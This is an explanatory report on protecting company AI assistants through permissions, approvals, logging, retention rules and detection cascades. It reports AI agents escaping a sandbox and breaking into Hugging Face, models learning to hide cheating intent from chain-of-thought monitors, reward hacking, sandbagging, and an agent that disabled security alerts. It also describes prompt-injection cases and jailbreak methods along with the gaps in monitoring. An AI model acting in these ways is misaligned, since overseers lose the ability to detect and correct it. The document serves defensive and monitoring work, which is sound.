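Limits on tools work only if engineers configure them correctly, and small leaks are easy to overlook. In April 2026, AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the engineers' countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. It learned all this without breaking out of the sandbox, so a company that wants to keep information from an agent also has to keep that information out of the sandbox.

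The main drawback of removing permissions is lost usefulness, which varies a great deal between permissions. An assistant that never needs to delete files loses nothing when the company removes that permission, but one that handles customer correspondence would lose most of its value if it couldn't write to outside addresses. The company could instead switch on risky tools only when an employee asks for a task that needs them, though this means more administration and some waiting.

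### Human approval of risky actions

A company can keep a risky tool available and require a person to approve each use. This suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as paying an invoice or deleting a folder. The software can guarantee that nothing happens without approval, but the person may approve an attack by mistake, so the protection is still statistical.

An assistant can also ask for approval too often. If it asks 300 times a day and each decision takes 10 seconds, the employee spends 50 minutes on approvals. Many employees would start clicking "yes" without reading. Reviewing five payments a day takes under a minute, and the employee is more likely to notice an odd one.

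The approver also needs to see what the action will do. If the model writes the description, an injected instruction may influence the description as well as the action. The client can avoid this by showing the recipient, file and amount directly from the tool call. Even then, a request to share a document with a new supplier may look normal, especially to someone who does not know which suppliers the company uses.

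Approval also delays the work. An agent that starts a task at midnight may have to wait until morning, which removes much of the benefit of running it overnight. Companies will therefore be tempted to exempt agents from approval when nobody is watching them.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from steering actions

Some designs offer a stronger guarantee against prompt injection by deciding on the actions before the model reads anything from strangers. For the request to find a supplier's last email and draft a reply, the model would first write a fixed plan to search the mailbox, open the newest match and draft a reply. The system would open the email only after the plan was written. If the email contains an instruction to delete the "Project" folder, the system won't carry it out, because the plan has no step for deleting folders.

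CaMeL, a design of this kind published in 2025 by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, also tracks where each piece of data came from, so that code can check the source before a tool uses it. A rule might forbid sending an internal document to an address found in a stranger's email. Other published design patterns apply the same principle. In one, the model can only choose from a short list of approved actions and doesn't see the results. Another divides the work between a model that uses tools but never reads untrusted text and a second model that reads the text but has no tools.

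Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar designs out of their tests because the attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the scenarios they had selected, a very different result from the 71% to 100% in the table above. The study therefore did not measure how well these designs resist attacks in the remaining scenarios, where the right action depends partly on what the model reads.

Such tasks are common. For example, no one can usefully plan how to "Do whatever the client asks for in this email" before the email has been read. Nasr and colleagues therefore call these designs "not a panacea" and warn that they noticeably reduce usefulness because they suit only a limited set of tasks. A company could use them for routine work and send the rest to a person or to an assistant with fewer permissions.

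The guarantee covers the system's actions, not the truth of its text. If the supplier's email gives a false price, the draft reply may repeat it even though the system has followed its plan exactly. A fixed plan also doesn't stop a jailbreak, because the attacker is the user who writes the request. Engineers still have to write the rules correctly and update them when they add a tool.

### Whether imperfect blocking is worth the cost

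Adaptive attackers broke or badly weakened all 12 defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested.

A defence can be useful even if some attackers can break it, and few security measures are unbreakable. ARI, a US policy group, describes the goal as making attacks so difficult, expensive or risky that attackers give up or fail. Nasr and colleagues tested whether determined attackers could break each defence, and deliberately did not study how hard it was. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks. These may be most of the attacks an ordinary company receives.

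AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, so the second system's stronger safeguards made an attack take roughly 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

The time needed to jailbreak a model depends heavily on the topic. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, put it at about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. In 2026, the AISI red team, which Davies leads, got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). This suggests that strong protection may be spreading beyond biology, although a single result for one system is weak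 evidence.

These hours add to the time to harm. If a developer notices the failed attempts and suspends the account after three hours, an expert who needs seven hours has to start again with a new account, though they keep what they have learned. But only the first attacker has to spend this time. The 10-minute jailbreak was already public, so AISI's expert only had to find and apply it.

Getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one technique for avoiding the older classifiers, and to 49% under another. An attacker cannot always tell which answers are wrong, and in a laboratory a wrong answer could waste weeks. However, this is not a reliable defence, because AISI's jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of an unguarded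 model.

Failed attempts also leave traces. Anthropic's testers found about one high-risk vulnerability in the older classifiers for every 53,000 attempts, and an ordinary customer who sent that many suspicious requests would be easy to notice. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The researchers developed it on accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary account would probably have lost access after repeated flags.

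The competition run by Nasr and colleagues produced mixed results on how much extra effort a defence causes attackers. In one task with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the defence MELON reduced the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%. With GPT-5 on a low reasoning setting, the share rose slightly, from 1.9% to 2.4%. A company would have to test a defence with its own model before counting on it to delay attackers.

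Traces of failed attempts help less against prompt injection. An attacker who knows which assistant a company uses may be able to buy the same product, practise on a private copy and send the company a single email that works. The failed attempts then appear only in the attacker's account, if anyone records them at all. With a jailbreak of a hosted model, every attempt reaches the developer, so blocking and detection support each other much better.

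## What to log and how long to keep it

Detection and investigation both depend on records the system made before anyone suspected an attack. Monitoring software can flag a request to send a file outside the company only if the client logged it. An analyst cannot recover a missing record by giving the model the same input again, because the model may answer differently. A company therefore has to decide what to record before it knows which attacks it will face.

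### What to record at each step

The table follows the request from the first example, "find the supplier's last email about the contract and draft a reply". For each record, it gives one question that investigators could not answer without that record.

| Step | What to record | Question for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| The employee submits the request | Account, session, device and time | Did the employee log in, or someone with a stolen password? |
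| The client builds the first prompt | Versions of the model and of the company's instructions, tools offered, memories added | Did the attack start working after last week's update? |
| The model replies with a plan | The reply and every tool call it proposes | Did the model propose the harmful action, or did a fault in the client cause it? |
| The client runs a tool | Tool name, arguments and result | Which files left the company, and where did they go? |
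| The client adds the email to a new prompt | The email's identifier, its sender and how it arrived | Whose assistants have read the same email? |
| A guardrail checks the text | Score, threshold, version and decision | Did the filter miss the email, or flag it and let it through? |
| The employee approves an action | Who approved it, when, and what the screen showed | Did the employee know where the file was going? |
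| The client shows the answer | The final text | Did the employee act on false information? |

Natanzi and Tang recommend much the same records. They also want a system to track who authorised each action and which untrusted text influenced it. The log can show who authorised an action, but influence is harder to establish. If ten emails were in the prompt when the model proposed to send a file, the log does not show which of them caused it. An analyst can remove the emails one at a time and rerun the request, but this only shows which email makes the action more likely.

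Logging a document's identifier is of limited use without also logging where the document came from. A file on the shared drive may be an employee's own work or an attachment from a stranger that somebody saved there.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, so tools from different companies can read each other's records. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* names the fields for language model systems. A span is the record of one operation, such as a model call or a tool call.

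In the April 2026 version of the conventions, the record of a model call must contain the type of operation and the model's provider, along with the requested model and a conversation identifier when the application has them. The conventions also recommend recording token counts, the reason the model stopped, and the model that answered, which may be a more specific version than the one requested. For a tool call, they recommend recording the tool's name and an identifier for the call.

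Logging is off by default for most of what an investigator would want to read, including prompts, answers, the company's instructions, search queries, the identifiers of retrieved documents, and the arguments and results of tool calls. In the example of the leaked folder, the default records would show that the assistant used the mail tool 40 times in 40 minutes. A team might notice that pattern but could not tell from these records which documents had leaked or who had received them.

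OpenTelemetry leaves this content out because it is often large and sensitive. For production systems where volume or privacy is a concern, it recommends storing the content separately and referencing it in the span. Separate storage also suits a security team, because engineers can study slow requests without reading employees' email, and the company can delete the text after a month while keeping the rest of the record.

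The conventions do not cover everything in the table. A retrieved document should have an identifier and a relevance score, but the conventions do not include its origin. Their list of standard operations includes model calls, retrieval and tool calls, but not guardrail checks or human approval. Developers have to add these themselves or use a vendor's additions. In Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding*, for example, each finding has a risk category and a severity, with optional fields for the score, the decision and the version of the policy that triggered it. Microsoft also makes recording the checked text opt-in. NVIDIA requires developers to switch tracing on in the newer engine of its guardrail library.

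The conventions are also unfinished. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, still described them as under development in August 2026 and advised users to track versions. This is good advice for security teams, because a detection rule that searches for a field by name will stop working without warning if an update renames the field.

### What providers record by default

Amazon's cloud service Bedrock lets companies rent models from several developers. According to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, Bedrock logs model calls only after the customer turns logging on. It then records the full request and response, the time, the model and the identity that made the call.

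Even then, the log has gaps. It covers calls through only one of Bedrock's endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests), so a developer who moves an application to another endpoint may end the logging without realising it. The log records the identity of the software that called the model. If the assistant uses one identity for the whole company, every record may appear to come from the same user unless the developers attach the employee's identifier to each request. The log also covers only model calls, so the client's own log has to record what the mail tool sent. The supplier's email will still appear in the Bedrock log because the client puts it into the next prompt.

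Coding assistants often have similar defaults. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* uses Copilot in the code editor VS Code as its example. One setting turns on the export of records, and another adds the content of prompts and answers.

Model developers keep their own logs to look for misuse. OpenAI creates them by default for all use of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. They are for OpenAI's own monitoring, so a customer should not count on them for its investigation. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models on its cloud platform, emails the customer once it has confirmed abusive behaviour. This may be the first the customer hears of the problem, and Microsoft usually gives it a chance to explain or fix it.

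A company that rents a model cannot see some of the most useful evidence. It cannot read the model's internal calculations, which some developers' classifiers use, or see whether an attacker has tried the same technique on other customers.

### Joining records and delivering them quickly

One request to the assistant may leave records in the client, the model provider's service, the mail server and the guardrail. To link these records, the client creates a random trace identifier when the request arrives and passes it with every call, and each service writes the identifier into its records. OpenTelemetry arranges the linked records as a tree, with the agent's task at the top and each model call and tool call beneath it, so an analyst can follow the request in order.

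The chain breaks if a service, such as an old file server, does not pass the identifier on. Analysts then have to match records by time, and if the file server's clock is 30 seconds slow, a file may seem to leave before the assistant has read the email that caused the transfer. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add records by hand for tools that the automatic software does not cover.

A trace usually covers one request, but some attacks span several. Suppose an email causes the assistant to store a false bank account number in its memory on Monday, and the assistant uses the number in a payment on Friday. The two events have different trace identifiers and probably different conversation identifiers. Investigators can connect them only if the client gave the stored memory its own identifier and recorded which email it came from.

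Any delay in collecting records adds to D, because monitoring software cannot examine a record before it arrives. If a service sends its records every five minutes, an event waits two and a half minutes on average and up to five. The assistant in the earlier example sent a document every minute, so it could send five documents during a five-minute wait. AWS can deliver records in batch files or through a log service that can pass them on in real time. Batches are fine for later investigations, but a team that hopes to stop an attack within minutes needs the real-time records. Software that joins records from several services also has to wait for the slowest of them.

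### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

An agent that can delete files may also delete the record of what it did, either because of an injected instruction or by accident while tidying a folder to save space. Natanzi and Tang warn against relying on a prompt to prevent this, and say the system should be designed so that retrieved text cannot erase logs.

The client should write the log itself instead of asking the model to report what it did, and should immediately send each record to storage that the agent's account cannot change. The agent should not be able to read the log either, since it may contain other employees' requests.

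The settings that control logging need the same protection as the logs. AWS has a command that deletes Bedrock's logging configuration, and an agent that manages a company's cloud services might well have permission to run it. Bedrock also delivers its logs only to storage in the same cloud account, so a company that wants a copy that the account's administrators can't reach has to forward the records elsewhere. An alert that fires when records stop arriving would catch both deliberate deletion and ordinary faults.

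### Privacy and retention periods

A log of full prompts contains whatever employees typed and whatever the assistant read. This may include an employee's medical details, a password pasted into a question, and letters from customers who do not know the assistant exists. Collecting this in one searchable place gives attackers a new target. Natanzi and Tang include insiders with access to logs among the attackers a company should plan for. EU data protection law also forbids companies from keeping personal data for longer than their purpose requires.

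Developers delete most material fairly soon and keep flagged material much longer. Anthropic keeps flagged conversations from its commercial and consumer products for up to two years and the classifier scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *API and data retention* also gives retention periods for transcripts of sessions run on users' own machines.

| Material | Retention period |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, abuse monitoring logs | Up to 30 days by default, longer if the law or protection from harm requires it |
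| OpenAI API, zero retention | None after the request |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for business customers | 30 days, unless flagged or legally required |
| Anthropic, conversations that a commercial user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Anthropic, flagged conversations | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, classifier scores for flagged conversations | Up to 7 years |
| Anthropic, transcripts of sessions on users' machines | 6 years by default, or the period the customer sets |

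Customers who do not want the developer to keep anything, or who have no right to allow it, for instance because they handle medical records, can apply for zero data retention. OpenAI promises these customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) that it does not retain prompts or responses after processing a request and that its staff cannot review them. Under Anthropic's arrangement, the company still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and it keeps prompts and responses where the law or the fight against misuse requires it.

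OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about zero retention for their most capable models. Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of retention to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). This requirement applies even to organisations that otherwise have zero retention. Anthropic records every time a reviewer opens the data, and reviewers cannot alter that log.

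OpenAI still offers zero retention for its frontier models, although it accepts that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. Its existing checks for zero-retention customers cover each interaction separately, so they could miss someone who splits a dangerous project into many harmless-looking questions. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing a system called Private Safety Processing with early customers. Axios describes it as a way to find patterns of misuse across related interactions while sending OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal.

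If this works, it will protect customers' secrets better than Anthropic's policy does, even if somebody breaks into the developer's systems. But if OpenAI receives only the signal, its staff cannot go back to the conversations when they learn of a new technique, whereas Anthropic's staff have 30 days to do so. It is too early to tell how much misuse each approach will miss.

A zero-retention contract limits what the developer keeps, but the deploying company can still keep its own logs, and has more reason to because there may be no other copy. It should also check what its other tools leave out. For example, Anthropic's Compliance API gives companies records of their employees' use, but it does not capture sessions on users' machines when zero retention applies. A company whose programmers run coding agents on their laptops would have to collect those records another way, such as through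 Claude Code's OpenTelemetry export.

### Four ways to keep less

Storage is unlikely to be the main obstacle to logging for an ordinary company. Suppose 1,000 employees each make 20 requests a day, and each request involves five model calls of 50 kilobytes. That comes to 5 gigabytes a day, or 150 gigabytes a month, which fits on a laptop. Monitoring services may charge much more to keep the data searchable. Privacy is usually a stronger reason to keep less, but each way of reducing the logs makes some attacks impossible to detect later.

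| Approach | What a team can still find later | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The wording of an attack and the order of events | Whose data leaked, and sometimes where it went |
| Sampling | Frequent problems and long-term trends | Most individual attacks |
| Scores only | Accounts that often come close to the threshold | Attacks that the classifier scored as harmless |
| Everything for 30 days, flagged cases for longer | Almost anything recent, and older cases already flagged | Older attacks that nobody flagged |

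Redaction software replaces names, card numbers and other personal details before the client stores a record. It can also remove evidence, such as the outside address that received a stolen file. The company can reduce this problem by using the same code each time an address appears, so that analysts can still see when several employees' assistants wrote to the same address. Redaction also misses some secrets, because a password in a sentence may look like an ordinary word.

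If a company samples requests by keeping a random 1% of them, an injection that succeeds with a single email has a 99% chance of leaving no record. An attacker who makes 50 requests has about a 40% chance of leaving at least one record, but one request out of 50 rarely explains an attack. Keeping 1% of whole sessions is better for investigation, although it misses 99% of attackers who use only one session. The company could instead keep every request that looks suspicious, but it must see the content to judge that. The fields that OpenTelemetry specifies for sampling decisions at the start of a model call are the operation, provider, model and server address, which give little sign of an attack.

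Keeping only scores protects privacy well, but the company can't later rescore old prompts with a better classifier. Stored text can be checked again. Swanda and colleagues describe how Cisco's platform scans every prompt in its database against its text-matching rules, which can reveal an attack that earlier rules missed. Cisco stores a customer's prompts only with the customer's permission. For other customers it has only the guardrail's response, so it can't search their past prompts with new rules.

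Keeping full logs for a short period lets a team do all of this until the period ends. But if nobody notices an attack in that time, nobody flags its records, and they are deleted on schedule. If a breach went unnoticed for 198 days, the average in Farhang and Grossklags' data, a 30-day log would hold only the last 30 days of the attacker's activity.

For most companies, a reasonable compromise is to keep the full text for about 30 days and a short record without the text for a year. The short record would contain accounts, times, tool names, document identifiers, recipients in coded form and guardrail scores. It could also hold a fingerprint of each email the assistant read, so that a company that learns in June of a malicious email from January can check whose assistants opened an exact copy. The search would miss reworded copies because their fingerprints would be different.

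### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk, which include systems that rank job applicants but usually not ordinary email assistants. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk and help monitor how it works in use. Under Articles 19 and 26, both the provider and the company that deploys the system must keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

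The Digital Omnibus amendments entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

A company that deletes all its logs after 30 days would normally fall short of the Act's six-month minimum. But the Act requires logs of events and does not say that every log must contain the full text of prompts and answers. A company could therefore probably delete the text early and keep a short record of each event for at least six months, if that record is detailed enough to show when the system created a risk.

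## Detecting attacks during and after a session

Detection software can examine a conversation while the model is still writing, between an agent's actions, after the session, or alongside many other sessions over several days. Later checks can use more evidence, but they give an attack more time to do harm.

| When | What goes in | What comes out | Earliest alert | Main cost | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
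| While the model writes | The partial answer, or the model's internal activity | A score for each token or short chunk | Under a second | Computing on every answer | Text that is harmful only in context |
| Between actions | The user's request, recent steps and the proposed tool call | Approval or a flag | Seconds | A model call and a wait for each action | A harmful action that fits the request |
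| After a response or session | The whole transcript | A written assessment with a priority | Seconds to minutes | Reading long transcripts | Harm spread over several sessions |
| Over days | Records from many accounts | A group of linked accounts | Hours to days | Storage, privacy and analysts' time | A single attack from a single account |

The alert times are lower limits on D. If the software stops the session by itself, D ends with the alert. If a person has to read the alert first, D includes the wait for that person.

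### While the model is writing

Streaming classifiers score an answer as the model writes it. Some, like Anthropic's exchange classifier, read the text, while others are probes on the model's internal activity.

A model can still generate some harmful text before a score crosses the threshold. Qwen3Guard is a family of classifiers from Alibaba. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the streaming version detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases when the text included the model's reasoning, which is informal and harder to judge than a finished answer. At 50 tokens a second, 128 tokens take about 2.6 seconds. That is fast enough to stop an assistant from sending a file if the client waits for the score before running the tool. It may be too slow for a chatbot user who reads the text as it appears, because 128 tokens is roughly 100 words and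 could include the key harmful details.

Long answers also give a streaming classifier more chances to make a mistake. In its tests, *NExT-Guard* (2026) counted an answer as unsafe if the classifier triggered at any point. A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless token in 100,000 would flag about 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers, if its errors are independent.

The computation needed to check an answer as it is generated depends mostly on whether the classifier rereads the answer from the beginning at each check. Qwen3Guard's streaming version processes each new token once. An ordinary classifier that reread a 1,024-token answer every 32 tokens would process almost 17,000 tokens. *ADTGuard* (2026), which draws on several of the model's internal layers, added 2.33 milliseconds per token in a test with a small open model. An answer of about 1,000 tokens took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3,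 or 12% longer. The test handled one request at a time, so the delay may differ for a busy service.

Most of the delay disappears if the model keeps writing during the check. *SentGuard* (2026) checks chunks of about ten tokens and takes 36 milliseconds for each. In its test, 16 checks added 576 milliseconds when the model paused for each one. When the model wrote the next chunk during each check, only the final check added a delay, of 36 milliseconds. At the speeds tested, the model took at least 62.5 milliseconds to write ten tokens, so each check finished before the next chunk was ready.

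*Predict, Don't React* (2026) expresses this condition as the ratio of the classifier's decision time to the time the model takes per token. When the ratio is below 1, the decision arrives before the user would receive the next token. A classifier that needs 10 milliseconds can keep up with a model that writes a token every 25 milliseconds, but not with one that writes a token every 8 milliseconds. A company that switches to a faster model should measure the ratio again.

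Streaming classifiers can judge the text of an answer fairly well, but an agent may do harm without writing anything that looks harmful. Probes may help detect such harm. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task without doing what its developers intended. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, found a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour. There may be no such signal when an assistant follows an injected instruction to send a file, because it may treat sending the file as part of its job.

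### Between an agent's actions

A reviewer model can check each tool call before the client runs it. The client sends the reviewer the user's request, the assistant's recent steps and the proposed call, and the reviewer approves or flags it. If an employee asked for a summary of one contract and the assistant proposes to send a folder to an outside address, the reviewer can spot the mismatch before any document leaves. A classifier that received only the tool call would have little evidence of an attack, because assistants often send files for legitimate reasons.

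Waiting for the reviewer slows the agent down. If an agent makes 150 tool calls and each review takes two seconds, the task takes five minutes longer. The company could make the agent wait only for risky tools and review the other calls while the agent carries on. A few harmful actions may then go through before the reviewer raises an alert.

Some reviewers also read the agent's chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often stated that they planned to cheat. But when OpenAI penalised such thoughts in training, most of the cheating continued and the models learned to hide their intent. OpenAI therefore leaves a model's reward unchanged when its monitors flag something during training. OpenAI acknowledges that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control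 over what their reasoning reveals, so this evidence may become less reliable.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, another OpenAI study, found that reviewers performed better with full access to a model's outputs. A company that rents a model may not have that access. OpenAI has suggested showing users a summary of the reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. A reviewer who sees only the summary could miss the sentence that revealed the plan.

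The hardest attacks for a reviewer to detect at this stage are those that fit the request. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice, but a forged email has changed the account number. The payment appears to match the request, so the reviewer would need the supplier's payment history to notice anything wrong.

### After a response or a session

A reviewer that reads the whole transcript can connect steps that look harmless individually. It might notice that an agent searched for passwords in the morning and logged in to an unfamiliar server in the afternoon. But waiting for the whole transcript delays detection. If an agent works for six hours and the review starts when it finishes, an attack in the first ten minutes has a D of nearly six hours, even if the review takes one minute.

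Anthropic shortens this wait by having Claude review its own conversation after every response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The system adds a short instruction to the conversation, and Claude answers with a short assessment of whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at it, along with a one-sentence explanation.

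Self-assessment takes little compute because the server still holds the model's calculations for the conversation, so the model only has to process the added instruction and generate a few tokens of output. A separate reviewer would have to process the entire conversation, which could be 50,000 tokens long.

With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages treat the stronger classifier as correct, so they do not reflect attacks that both missed. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also report that, since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so it evidently does more than reproduce the stronger classifier's results. A jailbreak that changes the model's answers might also change its assessment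 of them, so a separate reviewer is a useful second check.

OpenAI used separate reviewers on its internal coding agents before it built its current system. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI coding agents monitoring system tracks chain of thought for misalignment*, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, along with others they had not. Matching the employees' reports is an easy test, because people report only what they notice. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level.

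Results also vary with the kind of misbehaviour. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs but missed some subtle cases. The auditing models detected 71% to 81% of cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, but all of those cases were synthetic. The models also raised three false alarms for every two real cases they caught, which would overwhelm human reviewers at a large company.

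### Across sessions and accounts

Some campaigns consist of requests that nobody would flag individually, such as translating a political message, so an analyst can detect the campaign only by looking at many requests together. In February 2025, OpenAI found a group using its models to write English social media posts criticising Chinese dissidents and to translate messages critical of the United States into Spanish for Latin American audiences. GZERO Media's *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool* also describes a romance scam run from Cambodia.

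Analysts first link accounts, for example through a shared payment card, similar wording or activity at the same hours. They then look for behaviour that is common within a linked group and rare elsewhere. Suppose 5% of harmless accounts translate political posts on a given day. One account doing so is not evidence of an attack. If 10 out of 20 accounts with the same payment card do so, the chance of a coincidence is about one in 90 million, provided that the accounts act independently. They may not, because they could belong to a news agency whose staff all do the same work. Analysts have to rule out such explanations before suspending anybody.

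This kind of detection is slow because the pattern has to build up before anyone can recognise it. It also depends on keeping records long enough to compare them, which zero-retention contracts limit. But it can expose projects that hardly use the developer's models. Peer Review, a Chinese surveillance tool, ran on an open model from Meta, and OpenAI discovered it only because the people building it used OpenAI's tools to debug its code.

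A deploying company can apply the same method to its own employees' accounts. It has fewer accounts to compare, but it knows who works in which department. If the AI assistants of five people in the accounting department all look up the same unfamiliar supplier in one week, a malicious email may be circulating.

### Sending suspicious cases to costlier reviewers

A company that ran its best reviewer on every session would spend nearly all of the money on harmless ones. In a cascade, a cheap detector screens everything, and the costlier reviewers receive only what it flags. In OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, the company describes a cascade with four layers, which it uses mainly to watch its own agents:

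1. Activation probes examine the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as many cases as possible and accepts extra false alarms.
2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, with the same context that the agent had when it acted.
3. An investigative agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's entire history and run code in an isolated environment.
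4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records, then decides whether to alert a person.

The third layer has separate investigators for security and alignment. The security investigator looks for incidents that require someone to step in, such as an agent leaving its sandbox, and the alignment investigator looks for behaviour that researchers should study.

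The highest-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes. When OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face intrusion, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today.

A cascade's weakness is that its later stages never examine attacks the first stage missed, so the share of attacks it catches is the product of the shares caught at each stage. In an invented example, a company has a million sessions, 100 of them attacks. The probe flags 90% of attacks and 5% of harmless sessions. The reviewer recognises 90% of the attacks it receives, and the investigator confirms 95% of those. Each review costs one cent.

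| Arrangement | Attacks caught out of 100 | Cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer reads every session | 86 | $10,000 |
| Cascade | 77 | $500 |
| Cascade, new technique that the probe flags half the time | 43 | $500 |
| The same, plus a random 5% of unflagged sessions | 45 | $975 |

The cascade cuts the cost of reviews by 95% but misses nine attacks, a tradeoff many companies would accept. Against the new technique, the probe misses half the attacks at the first stage. Even a perfect reviewer and a perfect investigator could then catch only 50 out of 100, so the company would have to improve the probe or pass more sessions on to the reviewer.

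OpenAI addresses this problem with the random sample in the last row. It is still assessing whether its probes detect unknown kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes did not flag. In the example, this costs almost as much as the original reviews and catches only two more attacks. The sample is mainly useful for revealing a kind of attack that the probe misses. The reviewer has about a 4% chance of catching any single missed attack, but if the probe misses 50 attacks that use the same technique, the chance of catching at least one is about 89%. The team can then search its logs for the others and retrain the probe.

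This calculation assumes that the reviewer does equally well on the attacks that the probe missed. If the company trained both on the same examples, they will probably miss some of the same attacks, and the sample will reveal less.

OpenAI has the reviewer check all of its most sensitive traffic instead of relying on the probes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, this covers all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and all frontier runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The reviewer runs these checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would mean a suspicious action waits about 15 minutes on average for its first review.

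The blog post *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares Anthropic's probe-first cascade with one from Google DeepMind. Anthropic's probe uses all of the model's layers and considers the question and answer together, while Google DeepMind's uses a single middle layer and only the input. Checking only the input allows an alert before the model writes anything, but it doesn't show whether the model went on to refuse.

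A cascade also misses attacks in traffic that never reaches it. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring in July and August 2026. They found that the monitoring may have failed to review about 10% of the Codex traffic it was supposed to cover between May and July. OpenAI says it has since fixed most of the weaknesses they found.

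OpenAI runs a version of the cascade for customers who use its most cyber-capable models with tools. This version can pause a conversation and send an automatic alert to a business customer, but it does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI's staff. A customer with nobody to read those alerts will gain little beyond the pause.

### Signals from outside the model

Network, identity and billing systems can reveal an attack without analyzing any text, so they can catch attacks that a classifier misses. A firewall can flag a connection to a server that the company has never used. An identity system can flag an employee who logs in from Leeds and then from Singapore twenty minutes later. If a company normally spends $200 a day on its assistant and the bill reaches $3,000 overnight, someone may have stolen a password, or an agent may be stuck in a loop.

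These alerts cost little because most companies already have the systems that produce them. They are also vague. A firewall alert does not identify the email that caused the transfer, so an analyst still needs the client's log. A spending alert can only be as fast as the billing data, so a company that receives its figures once a day may learn of the problem 24 hours late.

In July 2026, OpenAI depended on another company to detect an intrusion by OpenAI's own agents. Its monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running on the evaluations in which the agents broke into Hugging Face, so a better classifier would not have helped unless OpenAI had also run it on those evaluations. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and disclosed it publicly, and OpenAI then established that its own models were responsible.

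Users notice some failures before any software does. An employee who finds a strange message in the sent folder can report it, though many people will delete it instead. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) found that reasoning models can identify previously unknown kinds of misbehaviour from the way users respond to a model, without waiting for a formal report. The method works best when users can see that something has gone wrong, which they often can't with a prompt injection.

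Bug bounty reports and warnings from other companies can arrive before an attack. If a tester reports a jailbreak that nobody has used yet, the developer can fix it before there is an incident to detect. Cisco's system collects research papers, security blogs and vendors' reports every night. Swanda and colleagues give each item a priority score from 0 to 5, based on the technique, the models affected, the credibility of the source and how easy the attack is to carry out. Analysts review the highest-scoring items first. Research papers that have not been peer reviewed score lower for credibility. This is a sensible way to filter out speculation, but it could delay the response to a jailbreak that first appears in such a paper.

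Outside signals need protection from the agent as much as logs do. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent that was told not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notifications and disabled the security alerts. It apparently meant no harm, but an attack while they were off could have gone unnoticed.

### Accuracy on new attacks

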